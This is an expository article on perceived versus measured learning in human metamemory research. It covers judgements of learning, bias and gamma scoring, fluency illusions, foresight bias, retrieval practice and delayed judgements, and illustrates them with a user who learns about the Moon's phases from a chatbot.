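# Perceived learning, delayed retention and how AI systems should report whether their explanations worked

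## Learning, performance and judgements of learning

Perceived learning is a person's own estimate of how much they have learned or understood. Measured learning is what the same person can do on a test, without the book, teacher or computer that taught them. Psychologists study how the two relate as part of metamemory, which covers what people believe about their own memory and how they monitor and control it. Dunlosky and Thiede (2013), in *Metamemory*, trace the basic method to Joseph Hart. In 1965 he asked people general-knowledge questions and, when they had no answer, asked whether they would recognise the right one in a multiple-choice list. He then gave them the list. Their predictions were better than chance, but the main advance was checking them, since some earlier psychologists had taken introspective reports at face value.

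The same check applies to people who learn from AI systems. Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the Moon has phases. The chatbot explains that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, and that people on Earth see more or less of the lit half as the Moon orbits. The user follows each step and types "that makes sense". A week later, a niece asks the user the same question, and the user says it has to do with the Earth's shadow, which causes lunar eclipses, not phases. The user's remark may have been true when typed, but it was about following an explanation on a screen, and answering the niece required explaining the phases from memory.

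### What the user could do, and when

At least four different abilities pass under the name of "having learned" why the Moon has phases:

- Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while the material, teacher or AI is still available. Here the user answers questions about the Moon with the chat window open.
- On an immediate unaided test, the user closes the window and explains the phases straight away.
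- Delayed retention is what the user can still explain without help after at least a day. The length of the gap matters, since a score after one day and a score after a month can differ a great deal.
- Transfer is the use of what one has learned on a problem that was not part of the teaching. If people on Earth see a new Moon, how does the Earth look from the Moon? (Full.) The chatbot never mentioned this, but someone who understood the geometry can work it out.

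Transfer can be tested immediately or after a month, so these four measures do not form a single scale. Pan and Bjork (2020) consider learning successful when people retain it over weeks, months and years and can transfer it to situations unlike the original training.

The list rests on an older distinction between learning and performance. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes that support long-term retention and transfer, and performance as temporary fluctuations observable during study or just after it. By these definitions, even a perfect score on the immediate unaided test is performance. Many studies report such scores as learning, which is reasonable as long as they also state the interval between study and test.

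The distinction matters because performance is often a poor guide to learning. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1929 experiment in which two groups studied lists of words until they could recall every one. One group stopped there, while the other continued for the same number of trials again, although its score could not rise any further. On tests up to 28 days later, the group that continued remembered more, so the two groups had learned different amounts despite identical perfect scores. Performance can also improve more than learning does. Learners usually make fewer errors during practice when trainers physically guide their movements, but people who practise without guidance tend to retain the skill better.

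Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2013), in *Self-Regulated Learning*, give a reason why help can make people appear to have learned more than they have. What a person can retrieve from memory depends on the cues available. During study the material is recent and the page is full of prompts, and neither condition holds later. Their point about ordinary study also applies easily to chatbots. In the example, the phrase "lit half" was on the user's screen, but the niece did not supply it.

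### Collecting a judgement of learning

A judgement of learning is a person's prediction, made during or after study, of how well they will remember the material on a later test. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, reserved the term for items the person can recall at the time of judging. Dunlosky and Thiede define it more loosely, as the judged likelihood of remembering recently studied items, and most experiments use this definition.

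In the usual procedure, people study items one at a time and, after each, estimate the chance from 0 to 100 percent that they will remember it. Some experimenters ask only for a yes or a no. In *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed Chinese students 20 Swahili words with their translations for ten seconds each. After each word, the students chose between "I will remember it" and "I will not". They then did algebra for a minute, to clear the last few words from mind, and took the test.

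A researcher can also ask for one judgement about a whole set of items. Finn and Tauber (2015), in *When Confidence Is Not a Signal of Knowing*, describe an experiment in which people studied sets of word pairs and predicted how many they would recall. For a text, the researcher can ask what share of the test questions the reader expects to get right. A single judgement is quicker and closer to how people think about an explanation, but it doesn't show which parts of the text the reader thinks they know.

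Timing also matters. Nelson and Narens pointed out that people who judge how well they have learned an item immediately after studying it may be relying on short-term memory, which won't help them in an exam next week. Their early results suggested that people predict their later performance better after a brief delay.

Judgements of learning are easy to confuse with other judgements. People can also estimate before studying how hard something will be to learn, predict whether they would recognise an answer they cannot recall, or say how sure they are of an answer they have just given. Nelson and Narens noted that difficulty estimates made before study, judgements of learning and predictions about unrecalled answers do not correlate highly with one another. A result about one judgement therefore may not hold for another.

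Felt learning is a wider category than any of these. It covers any rating of how much a person has learned or understood, from a seven-point scale at the end of a lecture to the words "that makes sense". A judgement of learning refers to a particular test, so researchers can measure its error against the test score. They usually can't do this with a felt-learning rating, because it isn't tied to a test. For example, six out of seven for "I understood this well" does not mean 86 percent correct. Researchers can still check whether people or lessons with higher ratings also have higher test scores.

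### How a wrong judgement becomes a learning problem

Psychologists care about these predictions because people act on them. Nelson and Narens divide a learner's mind into an object level, where the learner reads, memorises and recalls, and a meta-level, where the learner keeps a rough model of how that work is going. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta-level, and control sends back instructions to carry on, try another method or stop.

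In this account, a student preparing for an exam first decides how well they want to know the material on the day, then raises that target to allow for what they expect to forget before then. Nelson and Narens call the raised target the norm of study. After each attempt at an item, the student judges how well they now know it. If the judgement falls short of the norm, the student studies the item longer, perhaps with a different strategy, and judges again. The student stops studying the item once the judgement reaches the norm.

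Students can make two errors in this loop. They may overrate what they know now, or underestimate how much they will forget. An experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe provides evidence of the second error. Three groups studied word pairs and predicted their recall on a test, which one group would take immediately, another after one day and the third after one week. The groups made equivalent predictions, but actual recall fell as the interval grew.

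Students who study until they feel sure of an answer can still forget much of the material. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure of getting it right. They later recalled 49 percent. Each item had only one study period, and Nelson and Narens note that people routinely master things over repeated attempts, so the figure should not be generalised to all study. Finn and Tauber also cite an experiment in which students practised recalling definitions, and those who were overconfident about their answers stopped sooner. In a survey of 472 college students, 64 percent said they do not go back to material once they feel they have mastered it. However, Bjork and colleagues note that students who use flashcards say they keep going until they have recalled an answer three or more times,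 which is much more cautious than what students do in laboratories.

On this account, when the user said "that makes sense", they were also deciding to close the window. Underconfidence is also a problem, though a milder one, because learners spend hours on things they already know.

### Bias and relative accuracy

Researchers score judgements in two main ways. Bias compares the overall level of the judgements with the overall level of the results:

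bias = average judgement − average score

A positive value is overconfidence, a negative one underconfidence. Relative accuracy is about order: did the person give higher judgements to the items they later got right than to the items they got wrong? The standard measure is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma. To compute it, take every pair made up of one remembered and one forgotten item. The pair is concordant if the remembered item had the higher judgement, and discordant if the forgotten item had it. Pairs with equal judgements drop out. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

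gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

which runs from −1 (always the wrong way round) through 0 (no better than chance) to +1 (always right).

Take a person who studies four items and judges the chance of recalling them at 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent. On the test they recall only the second and the fourth. The average judgement is 75 and the score is 50 percent, so bias is +25 points. For gamma there are four pairs to look at:

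- 80 (remembered) against 90 (forgotten): discordant
- 80 (remembered) against 70 (forgotten): concordant
- 60 (remembered) against 90 (forgotten): discordant
- 60 (remembered) against 70 (forgotten): discordant

So C is 1, D is 3, and gamma is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. This person was too confident overall and tended to be more confident about the items they got wrong than the ones they got right.

The two faults are independent, as small changes to the example show.

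| Judgements (percent) | Items recalled | Bias | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 80, 70, 60 | second and fourth | +25 | −0.5 |
| 90, 80, 70, 60 | first and second | +25 | +1 |
| 65, 55, 45, 35 | second and fourth | 0 | −0.5 |
| 65, 55, 45, 35 | first and second | 0 | +1 |

The person in the second row overestimates their memory by 25 points but knows exactly which items to restudy, while the person in the third row predicts their total perfectly but would restudy mostly the wrong ones. Nelson and Narens preferred gamma partly because its expected value doesn't change when a person becomes more or less confident overall.

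Both measures have limitations. Bias depends on the test as much as on the person, since the same judgements look more overconfident when the test is harder. It also depends on the score, and Hu and colleagues warn that this can make good learners look like good judges of their own learning for purely arithmetical reasons. Gamma is undefined for anyone who gives every item the same judgement, or who remembers everything or nothing. Multiple-choice tests also distort gamma, because a person may rightly say that they will not remember an item and then guess the answer, which counts against them. This affects weak learners most because they guess most.

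To avoid the guessing problem, Hu and colleagues pooled 43 experiments in which 2,406 people recalled answers rather than picking them from a list. People who remembered more had slightly lower gammas (a correlation of −0.10). The effect is small, but the researchers found it again, with a correlation of −0.23, when they measured learning ability and relative accuracy on separate tasks in 102 students. The most likely reason is that strong learners remember many items they had expected to forget, and every such item can create discordant pairs. On overall level, the same students showed the familiar opposite pattern, in which weak performers overestimate themselves most. A researcher could therefore use the same data to conclude that either strong or weak learners judge their own learning better, depending on the measure.

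### Level, items and method

Learners can also misjudge which way of teaching or studying worked better, an error that neither bias nor gamma measures. In a series of experiments that Bjork and colleagues summarise, 90 percent of students did better on material they had studied at spaced intervals than on material they had studied in one block, yet 72 percent said afterwards that the single block had been more effective. Among British postal workers who learned a new keyboard system in the 1970s, those who spread out their practice retained the skill better but were less satisfied with the training, because they could see themselves falling behind colleagues who practised for longer each day. They correctly saw that they were behind at the time, but mistakenly took this as evidence that their training method was worse.

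A judgement of learning may be wrong about how much a person has learned, which items they have learned, or which method taught them more. A student deciding whether to stop studying needs to judge how much they have learned accurately, while one choosing what to revise needs to rank the items correctly. A developer comparing two chatbot explanations could tolerate users overrating their learning by 25 points if they did so equally for both, because the better explanation would still get the higher rating. If users overrate one explanation more than the other, the worse one may get the higher rating, and collecting more ratings will not correct this. Which errors occur depends on the cues people use to judge their learning, including fluency, the ease with which they perceive, read, follow or recall something.

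## The cues people use to judge what they will remember

Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, defended the cue-utilisation account, in which people infer how well they will remember something from whatever cues they have, such as fluency. The rival direct-access hypothesis holds that people check the strength of a memory directly, without needing such cues, and report the result. It offers a simple explanation for why predictions are often right, because memory strength would determine both the prediction and the test score.

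Koriat sorted these signs into three classes. Intrinsic cues are features of the material that make it look easy or hard, such as whether the two words in a pair are related. Extrinsic cues are the circumstances of study, including how often and for how long a person saw an item and what they did to memorise it. Mnemonic cues come from the learner's experience of how easily they read an item, how familiar it seemed or how fast an answer came to mind. Learners can reason explicitly from intrinsic and extrinsic cues ("I have seen this twice, so I should remember it"). Both kinds of cue also change how easy studying feels, and that feeling can influence a judgement without deliberate reasoning. For the person who asked a chatbot about the Moon, how smoothly the explanation read was a mnemonic cue.

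On this account, the accuracy of a judgement depends on the validity of its cues, meaning how closely they correlate with the later test score. Many cues are fairly valid. Koriat cites a study in which people rated the difficulty of items before studying them, and these ratings correlated at about 0.50 with what they later recalled. One person's judgements also predict another person's recall moderately well, probably because the same items are hard for both. Koriat, Ackerman and colleagues (2009) note that, across many experiments with word pairs, young adults are moderately accurate at predicting which items they will recall.

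People can also give a valid cue the wrong weight. In Koriat's four experiments, the difficulty of a word pair affected predictions and recall similarly, but repetition and longer exposure raised predictions less than they raised recall. Koriat also describes a study in which people practised related pairs until they had recalled them twice and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them eight times. They predicted that they would remember the related pairs better, but they later remembered the unrelated pairs better. Koriat argues that people judge items by comparing them with one another, so they notice that one pair is harder than the next and neglect how much they have practised.

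### Ease of perception

Rhodes and Castel (2008) showed people words in 18-point or 48-point print and asked how likely they were to remember each one. They thought they were more likely to remember the words in larger print, although size made no reliable difference to recall. Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf (2026), in *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, found the same illusion in four further experiments. In the first, with 156 students, print size explained 33% of the variation in predictions and 4% of the variation in recall, after setting aside variation explained by other factors (partial eta squared of 0.33 and 0.04). The students recalled the words in larger print slightly better, so they were exaggerating a small effect.

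Predictions and recall can also move in opposite directions. In another experiment, 16 American students read words aloud from a screen. Half of the words stayed up for two and a half seconds, while a row of Xs replaced the others after 83 milliseconds. The students could identify nearly all the masked words, but with more effort. They predicted they would recall 10.7 of the 22 clear words and 8.6 of the 22 masked ones. In fact they recalled 3.8 clear words and 5.4 masked ones, probably because working out a masked word leaves a stronger memory.

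This reversal depends on how the experimenter collects the judgements. Another 16 students judged each word straight after seeing it. They again predicted that they would recall more of the clear words, at 75 percent against 58, but they no longer recalled more of the masked ones. Stopping to judge every word may have interrupted the extra processing that had helped the first group.

### Ease of retrieval

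People also expect to remember an answer that comes to mind quickly. In *The Mismeasure of Memory*, Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) asked students 20 general-knowledge questions. For each question, the students pressed a key as soon as they had an answer, typed it and estimated the chance that they could write it on a blank sheet 20 minutes later, without seeing the questions. They then labelled maps of American states for ten minutes and took the test.

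The researchers divided each student's answers into four groups by speed. The fastest group took 2.8 seconds on average and the slowest 10 seconds. Predictions were highest for the fastest answers and lowest for the slowest, while recall showed the reverse pattern. Response time had a gamma correlation of −0.35 with prediction and +0.13 with recall. The effect on memory was small, but it was enough to make the predictions useless for telling which answers the students would recall (a gamma of −0.04).

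Benjamin and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing knowledge of facts from memory of events. A student who instantly knows that Paris is the capital of France hardly notices answering, while one who searches for ten seconds has an experience to remember. That experience would have helped on the blank-sheet test, which measured memory for what had happened in the experiment.

In a further experiment, 103 students studied lists of 13 words. After each list, they wrote down the words they could recall and predicted whether they would recall each one again at the end of the session. The words they wrote first tended to be the last ones on the list, which were still in short-term memory. The students predicted that they would recall 52 percent of these again, and recalled 49 percent. They predicted that they would recall 42 percent of the words they wrote last, and recalled 60 percent.

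The researchers also ran a version with short lists of word pairs and split the students by how much they recalled. Those with poorer recall gave high predictions to the last pair on each list, which they were especially likely to forget. Those with better recall avoided this error, whereas Hu and colleagues found slightly lower relative accuracy among better learners. The two results are compatible because a person can avoid one particular error and still be poor at ranking items overall.

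Benjamin and colleagues chose tasks in which fast retrieval was a bad sign for later recall, but they stress that it is very often a good one. Koriat and Ma'ayan (2005), in *The effects of encoding fluency and retrieval fluency on judgments of learning*, studied a more ordinary case. They let 27 students study 90 word pairs for as long as they liked. The students then saw the first word of each pair, tried to recall the second and predicted whether they would recall it on the final test. They did this immediately, about a minute or about three and a half minutes after studying the pair.

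| Correlation | Immediately | After about 3.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Study time with prediction | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Retrieval time with prediction | −0.11 | −0.75 |
| Retrieval time with final recall | −0.07 | −0.87 |

(Retrieval times count a failure to answer as the slowest possible response. The last row gives gammas.)

Immediately after study, the students gave lower predictions to pairs that had taken them longer to learn. This was reasonable, since they did recall those pairs slightly less often. A few minutes later, they based their predictions on how quickly the word came to mind, which by then predicted recall very well. This may be partly because retrieving a word can strengthen the memory of it.

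In a second experiment, the computer showed each pair for either 3 or 12 seconds, so the students had no control over study time. In this experiment, more time raised predictions from 51 to 58 percent and recall from about 54 to 68 percent. People therefore treated long study as a bad sign when they chose the time themselves and as a good sign when the computer chose it, and they were right in both cases. *Knowing by Doing* (Koriat, 2015) describes a general pattern in which judgements fall with the effort an item demands and rise with the effort a learner decides to invest. Koriat (2008) tested the saying "easy come, easy go" but found that people remember easily learned items better.

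Fast retrieval was a misleading cue in one set of experiments and a useful one in the other because the conditions differed. Koriat and Ma'ayan's final test used the same prompts as the earlier recall attempt, and after a few minutes the pairs had left short-term memory. In the general-knowledge experiment, the final test gave no prompts, and in the word lists, the fastest answers came from short-term memory. Recalling a flash card quickly an hour after last seeing it is therefore a much better sign of later recall than recalling it quickly after five seconds. But all of these final tests took place in the same session, so they do not show how well retrieval speed predicts what a person will remember a day or a week later.

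### Judging with the answer in view

Learners usually judge what they know while looking at the material, including the answers they will later have to recall on a test. An answer can seem obvious next to its question but not come to mind when the question appears alone. Koriat and Bjork (2006), in *Mending Metacognitive Illusions*, call the resulting error in judgment foresight bias.

Researchers study these judgments with word pairs whose association is much stronger in one direction. When people see "umbrella" and say the first word they think of, 70 percent say "rain". When they see "rain", only 4 percent say "umbrella". A learner who studies "rain–umbrella" sees a close connection, but the test shows only "rain", which brings many other words to mind.

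In their experiment, 96 students at the University of Haifa studied Hebrew pairs of this kind for three seconds each. Half of the related pairs ran in the easy direction (like umbrella–rain) and half in the hard direction (like rain–umbrella). The students predicted they would recall 78 percent of the easy pairs and 73 percent of the hard ones, but they recalled 88 and 66 percent. They expected a gap of about 5 points, and the real gap was 22. They were overconfident only about the hard pairs. In three earlier experiments, people overestimated their recall of hard pairs by about 20 points and were roughly right about easy ones.

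Foresight bias can occur even without a strong association. In the earlier experiments, people were also overconfident by about 13 points for randomly matched words, apparently because they could find some connection between almost any two words. Similarly, the user who read about the Moon had no reason to think of the Earth's shadow while the right explanation was on the screen.

### Neglecting forgetting and further study

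In the experiment by Koriat, Bjork, Sheffer and Bar (2004) described earlier, people predicted about the same recall whether the test was immediate or a week away. Cue utilisation explains this result, because a word pair is just as easy to read and connect whether the test is today or next week. The same researchers found that people who estimated their recall for several intervals did expect to forget. People therefore know about forgetting, but often don't use that knowledge unless something draws their attention to it. Koriat had noted in 1997 that other study conditions affect people's judgements when each person meets several of them, but not when each person meets only one.

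Learners also neglect future improvement. In three of the experiments by Navarro-Báez and colleagues, students were told after each word whether they would see it once or twice before the test. Seeing a word twice greatly improved recall (partial eta squared of 0.86 in the first experiment), but the announcement hardly changed students' predictions (0.03). Psychologists call this stability bias, because people judge as if their memory will stay as it is now.

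### Experience or belief

Psychologists disagree about how fluency affects judgements. People might find large print easier to read and mistake that ease for a sign that they will remember the word. Or they might believe that words in large print are memorable because they stand out, even if they feel no easier to read. The answer matters for correcting the error, since teaching can change a false belief, but a person who knows that a feeling is misleading may still have it.

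Some of the best evidence that direct experience affects these judgements comes from a priming study that Benjamin and colleagues cite. When words were flashed too briefly for people to notice, people gave those words higher judgements of learning but did not recall them any better. It is hard to see how people could have applied a belief about something they had not noticed.

Koriat and Ma'ayan's second experiment provides similar evidence. People predicted better memory for pairs they had seen for 12 seconds than for pairs they had seen for 3. The extra time seems to have raised predictions mainly by making the words easier to retrieve, more than through a belief that more study helps. When the researchers compared pairs that people had retrieved at similar speeds after a delay, the predictions for the 3-second and 12-second pairs were almost identical. Koriat and Ma'ayan caution that this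 evidence is correlational.

The case for belief is strongest for print size. The early experiments did not measure whether people read 48-point words faster than 18-point ones, and Navarro-Báez and colleagues cite three later studies in which beliefs played a larger role than fluency. Results for upside-down words are also hard to reconcile with a simple fluency account, in which difficult reading automatically lowers judgements. In one experiment, students predicted almost the same recall for inverted and upright words (48 and 47 percent), although inverted words are harder to read. They recalled 35 percent of the inverted words and 25 percent of the upright ones.

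Researchers can separate the two explanations in several ways. They can measure reading times and check whether people judge the words they read faster to be more memorable. They can also describe an experiment to people who did not take part and ask them to predict its results. If these people make the same error as the learners, belief alone could explain it, although the learners might still have relied on experience. Such checks are necessary in cases like the masked words. People may predict worse memory for these words because they take more effort to read, but someone who has just seen a word vanish could easily believe that it will be hard to remember.

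The evidence so far suggests that belief explains much of the effect of print size on people's judgments of what they will remember, while direct experience explains most of the effect of retrieval speed.

### Attempts at correction

Koriat and Bjork compared two ways of reducing foresight bias. After the first list and test, half of their 96 students did unrelated tasks, so that only their experience of the test could help them. The other half estimated, for ten new word pairs, what percentage of people would say the second word on seeing the first. The experimenter then showed them the true percentages, discussed the largest errors with them and explained the theory that seeing both words together makes the answer seem more obvious than it is. In each half, some students then studied the same list again and the others studied a new one.

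The table shows how much higher the students' predicted and actual recall were for easy pairs than for hard ones, in percentage points.

| Method and second list | Predicted gap, first list | Predicted gap, second list | Actual gap, second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, same list | 4.2 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Theory, same list | 4.5 | 13.2 | 8.2 |
| Practice, new list | 7.0 | 7.1 | 20.9 |
| Theory, new list | 6.5 | 19.0 | 18.0 |

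Both methods helped when the students saw the same pairs again, but only the theory helped with new ones. Koriat and Bjork conclude that practice had taught the students which particular pairs were hard, but not why.

Students who had learned the theory also became underconfident by about 20 points on both easy and hard pairs. On the new list, they predicted that they would recall 72 percent of the easy pairs and 53 percent of the hard ones, but they recalled 91 and 73 percent. They judged the gap between the two types correctly, but their relative accuracy across the whole list did not improve, with a gamma of 0.72 on the first list and 0.70 on the second.

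A second experiment, with 48 students, tested whether the theory would also change how people study. On the first list, students spent about the same time on easy and hard pairs, as would be expected if they could not tell which were which. Those who learned the theory and then received a new list spent relatively more time on the hard pairs, but this group had only 12 students and the change was not statistically significant. The extra time also did not detectably improve their recall of hard pairs relative to easy ones.

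Navarro-Báez and colleagues had less success with feedback. In four experiments, 434 people, nearly all of them students, studied three lists of 40 words and took a test after each. Some received no feedback. In the first experiment, others saw which words they had recalled, sorted by print size and number of presentations, and some also saw their own predictions beside the results. Another group saw the average results of earlier participants. None of this feedback reduced the effect of print size or the neglect of further study more than no feedback did. In the second experiment, one group received all of this information, again with no benefit.

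The researchers then added a written explanation of the illusions. For example, they told students that large words may seem more memorable because they stand out, but that this impression is misleading. In the third experiment, students who received the explanation began to take the announced second presentation into account by the third list, though still far too little. The fourth experiment did not replicate this advantage over students without feedback.

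Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the failure. After the feedback in the last two experiments, between 72 and 90 percent of the students correctly said that they had recalled more of the words they saw twice. After the second and third lists, a little under half said that print size had made no difference. Even the students who gave these answers did not adjust their predictions to match. Navarro-Báez and colleagues suggest that people can hold a correct general belief but not think of it when judging a particular word.

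The students improved somewhat with experience alone. In the three experiments that also varied the number of presentations, the effect of print size shrank from list to list whether or not they received feedback. In statistical models of all four experiments, the students also became better at predicting which words they would recall.

Several differences could explain why Koriat and Bjork's explanation changed judgements of new items but the German feedback did not. Their experimenter worked through examples with each student in person and reminded the students, before they studied the second list, to apply the theory. Navarro-Báez and colleagues note that successful warnings in earlier research were also detailed and tailored to the individual. The illusions also differed, and no experiment has yet compared the two approaches on the same illusion.

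## How delay and self-testing change both memory and judgement

Many experiments on judgements of learning end with a test in the same session, but the study method that produces higher scores after five minutes can produce lower scores after a week. The best-known example compares rereading with retrieval practice, in which people learn material by recalling it from memory.

### Rereading and recall

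Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 120 students at Washington University two short passages, one about the Sun and one about sea otters. The students read one passage for two seven-minute periods. They read the other for seven minutes and then spent seven minutes writing down everything they could remember, without feedback. For the final test they again wrote down all they could remember, 40 of them after five minutes, 40 after two days and 40 after a week.

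| Percentage of the passage recalled | After 5 minutes | After 2 days | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read twice | 81 | 54 | 42 |
| Read once, then recalled once | 75 | 68 | 56 |

Rereading led practice testing by 6 points after five minutes but trailed it by 14 points at both longer intervals. Each student used both methods for the same length of time, so neither ability nor study time can explain the reversal. Extra exposure to the text can't explain it either, because rereading showed students the whole passage, while they recalled only about 70 percent of it on the practice test.

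In a second experiment, 180 students each worked on one passage for four periods. Some read it in every period, some read it in three and recalled it in the last, and some read it once and recalled it three times. The students then rated how well they expected to remember it in a week, from 1 (not very well) to 7 (very well).

| Method | Times read | Recall after 5 minutes (%) | Recall after 1 week (%) | Predicted memory in a week (1–7) |
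|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reading periods | 14.2 | 83 | 40 | 4.8 |
| Three reading, one recall | 10.3 | 78 | 56 | 4.2 |
| One reading, three recall | 3.4 | 71 | 61 | 4.0 |

Students were asked how well they would remember the passage in a week, but their ratings followed the order of the five-minute scores. Those who had only reread the passage were the most confident and remembered the least after a week. The two groups that had practised recall did not differ reliably in their predictions or in their scores after a week. The predictions were ratings on a seven-point scale, so they do not measure how overconfident the students were. Each student had used only one method, so none of them compared the methods.

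The second experiment, unlike the first, has the weakness that the groups worked for different lengths of time. Reading periods lasted five minutes and recall periods ten, so the students who recalled the passage three times worked for 35 minutes and those who only reread it for 20. Some of the recall group's advantage after a week may have come from this extra time, although the extra time did not help them on the test given after five minutes.

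### Current access and durable storage

Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork explain such reversals by distinguishing two strengths of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, and storage strength is how firmly it is established and connected to other knowledge. A hotel room number has high retrieval strength during the stay but little storage strength, so the guest will have forgotten it a month later. A childhood friend's address may have high storage strength but be hard to recall. Only retrieval strength determines whether someone can answer a question now, but a memory with high storage strength is forgotten more slowly and is easier to relearn.

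According to this theory, recalling something increases its storage strength, and the increase is greater when recall is difficult. Rereading a passage that is still fresh keeps it accessible but adds little to its storage strength. That would explain both the pattern in the two tables and the students' confidence, because people can notice how easily something comes to mind but have no comparable sense of how long they will remember it.

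Nobody can measure storage strength separately from later performance, so the results fit the theory but don't prove it. Roediger and Karpicke list other explanations that could also be true. Recalling a passage may create more ways to retrieve it, or it may be good practice for a test that requires recall. Practice alone does not easily explain why the students who had recalled the passage did worse after five minutes.

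Bjork calls a condition of study a desirable difficulty if it makes learning slower or harder at the time but improves long-term retention. Examples include retrieval practice and spacing out repetitions of the same material.

### Preferring the less effective method

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, tested whether spacing also helps people learn a general pattern from examples. They expected spacing to hurt, since seeing several paintings by one artist in a row should make it easier to notice what they have in common. They showed 120 students 72 landscapes, six by each of 12 artists. Each painting appeared for three seconds with the artist's name. Paintings by six of the artists appeared in blocks, one artist at a time, and those by the other six were mixed together.

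After counting backwards for 15 seconds, the students saw new paintings by the same artists and chose a name for each. On the first 12 paintings, they correctly identified 61 percent of the work by artists from the mixed set and 35 percent of the work by artists from the blocks. The researchers then explained the two arrangements and asked which had helped more. Although 78 percent of the students had done better with mixing, 78 percent said that blocks had been at least as good. In a second experiment, mixing again led to better results, but 64 of the 72 students who expressed a preference chose blocks.

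These students made a different mistake from those who reread the passage about the Sun, because rereading did help for a few minutes, whereas studying in blocks already led to worse results seconds later. The students seem to have relied on how easily they noticed similarities while looking at the paintings. Taking the test did not correct their mistake, perhaps because they had forgotten which artists they had seen in blocks. When the researchers asked 28 of them how each artist's works had appeared, their answers were no better than chance for the artists shown in blocks.

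The benefit may have come more from the mixing than from the gaps in time. Alternating between artists puts different styles side by side and makes the differences easier to see. Carvalho and Goldstone (2014), in *Effects of interleaved and blocked study on delayed test of category learning*, note that mixing helps people learn very similar categories, while blocks emphasise what the members of one category share. A 1956 experiment that Kornell and Bjork cite found that blocks worked better for simple drawings that were easy to tell apart.

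### When difficulty does not help

A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. Kornell and Bjork asked 20 students to find and remember words that each completed six phrases, such as "fire" for "___ cracker", "___ truck" and "___ arm". Mixing the clues for different words made the puzzles nearly impossible to solve, and students later remembered only 22 percent of the words, compared with 34 percent when all six clues for a word appeared in a row.

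Retrieval practice probably has the same limit. The students who practised recalling the passages could already remember most of them, and Roediger and Karpicke suspect that tests help most when learners take them soon after study and do fairly well on them. A person who remembers almost nothing of an explanation has little to practise recalling, unless someone shows them the answer afterwards.

Psychologists also disagree about whether retrieval practice helps with complex material. In 2015, Tamara van Gog and John Sweller argued that its benefit shrinks or disappears when learners must keep several interacting elements in mind, as they do when following a worked solution. Jeffrey Karpicke and William Aue replied that van Gog and Sweller had no measurable definition of complexity and had left out studies that found benefits with complex material. They also argued that the experiments showing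 no benefit had used poor forms of practice, such as recalling single words or repeating the recall immediately. Their reply weakens the claim that complexity itself removes the benefit, but the size of the benefit is less certain for worked problems than for prose.

### Judging later, with the answer hidden

In 1991, Nelson and Dunlosky reported that people are much better at predicting which word pairs they will recall if they make the prediction some time after studying them. Someone might study "ocean–tree", go on to other pairs, and later see only "ocean" and estimate the chance of recalling "tree". *Study techniques differentially influence the delayed judgment-of-learning accuracy of adolescent children* (Hughes, Taylor and Thomas, 2018) reports that a 2011 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Tauber found a mean gamma of 0.77 for delayed judgements and 0.42 for immediate ones. Leaving out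 ties, a gamma of 0.77 means that the remembered item had the higher judgement in about 89 percent of comparisons between a remembered and a forgotten item, while a gamma of 0.42 means that it did in about 71 percent.

Dunlosky and Nelson (1994), in *Does the Sensitivity of Judgments of Learning (JOLs) to the Effects of …*, note that judgements become more accurate only when people make them after a delay and see just the first word of a pair. If both words are visible, people are again judging with the answer in front of them, the situation that produces foresight bias.

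The delay can be short. In their first experiment, Dunlosky and Nelson set a minimum delay of 30 seconds, during which students worked on other pairs. What people do during the delay may matter more than its length. *A Review of Judgments of Learning and Executive Functions in Spaced Learning* (2025) describes research in which immediate judgements became as accurate as delayed ones if people first did a demanding enough task, such as mathematics problems.

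Delayed judgements can also reveal which study method worked better. In that experiment, 36 students studied 60 word pairs, forming a mental image to link the words in half of the pairs and repeating the other half aloud. They recalled 59 percent of the imagined pairs and 25 percent of the repeated ones. Their delayed predictions were also higher for the imagined pairs, whereas people in earlier studies who judged each pair immediately had given similar predictions for both methods. In a second experiment, delayed predictions were likewise higher for spaced than for massed repetition. Across 28 experiments, delay reduced the misleading effect of print size on predictions but did not eliminate it.

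A delay doesn't guarantee accuracy if people have learned very little. Hughes and colleagues showed weakly related word pairs to children aged 11 and 12. One group saw each pair twice, for one second each time, and judged the pairs about five minutes later with the answers hidden. Their mean gamma was only 0.16. The final test was multiple choice, which partly explains the low figure. In *Delaying Students' Metacognitive Monitoring Improves Their Accuracy in Predicting Their Recognition Performance*, Thiede and Dunlosky found that judgements predict recognition less well than recall.

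Another group of children saw the pairs once and then tried to recall them, with feedback. They judged the pairs more accurately and scored 84 percent on the final test, compared with 61 percent for those who had seen the pairs twice. In Hughes and Thomas (2022), *When Memory and Metamemory Align*, students judged pairs two days after studying them, and those who could retrieve more answers at that point judged more accurately. Self-testing can therefore improve later judgements as well as memory, because people can retrieve more answers when they make those judgements.

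### Better access or a hidden test

Nelson and Narens had pointed out that immediate judgements may rely on short-term memory, and Nelson and Dunlosky used this to explain the effect of delay. After a delay, people can retrieve the answer only from long-term memory, as they will have to on the test. Koriat and Ma'ayan's results on retrieval speed fit this explanation.

Spellman and Bjork (1992), in *When Predictions Create Reality*, offered another explanation. A person who sees "ocean" and judges their memory of the missing word will often try to recall it, and this silent test can change what they remember later. Recalling "tree" leads them to give a high judgement and strengthens the memory, while failing to recall it leads to a low judgement and leaves the memory weak. The judgement predicts later recall better partly because making it widens the gap between strong and weak memories.

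Researchers have tested this explanation by briefly showing people the full pair after each delayed judgement, so that they saw even the words they had failed to recall a second time, after a gap. Recall of the low-rated pairs rose, and delayed judgements lost their advantage in accuracy. Spellman and Bjork's explanation predicts this result, but the result does not rule out the other explanation. Someone who correctly judges that they don't know a word may then learn it when they see the pair, which makes their prediction wrong.

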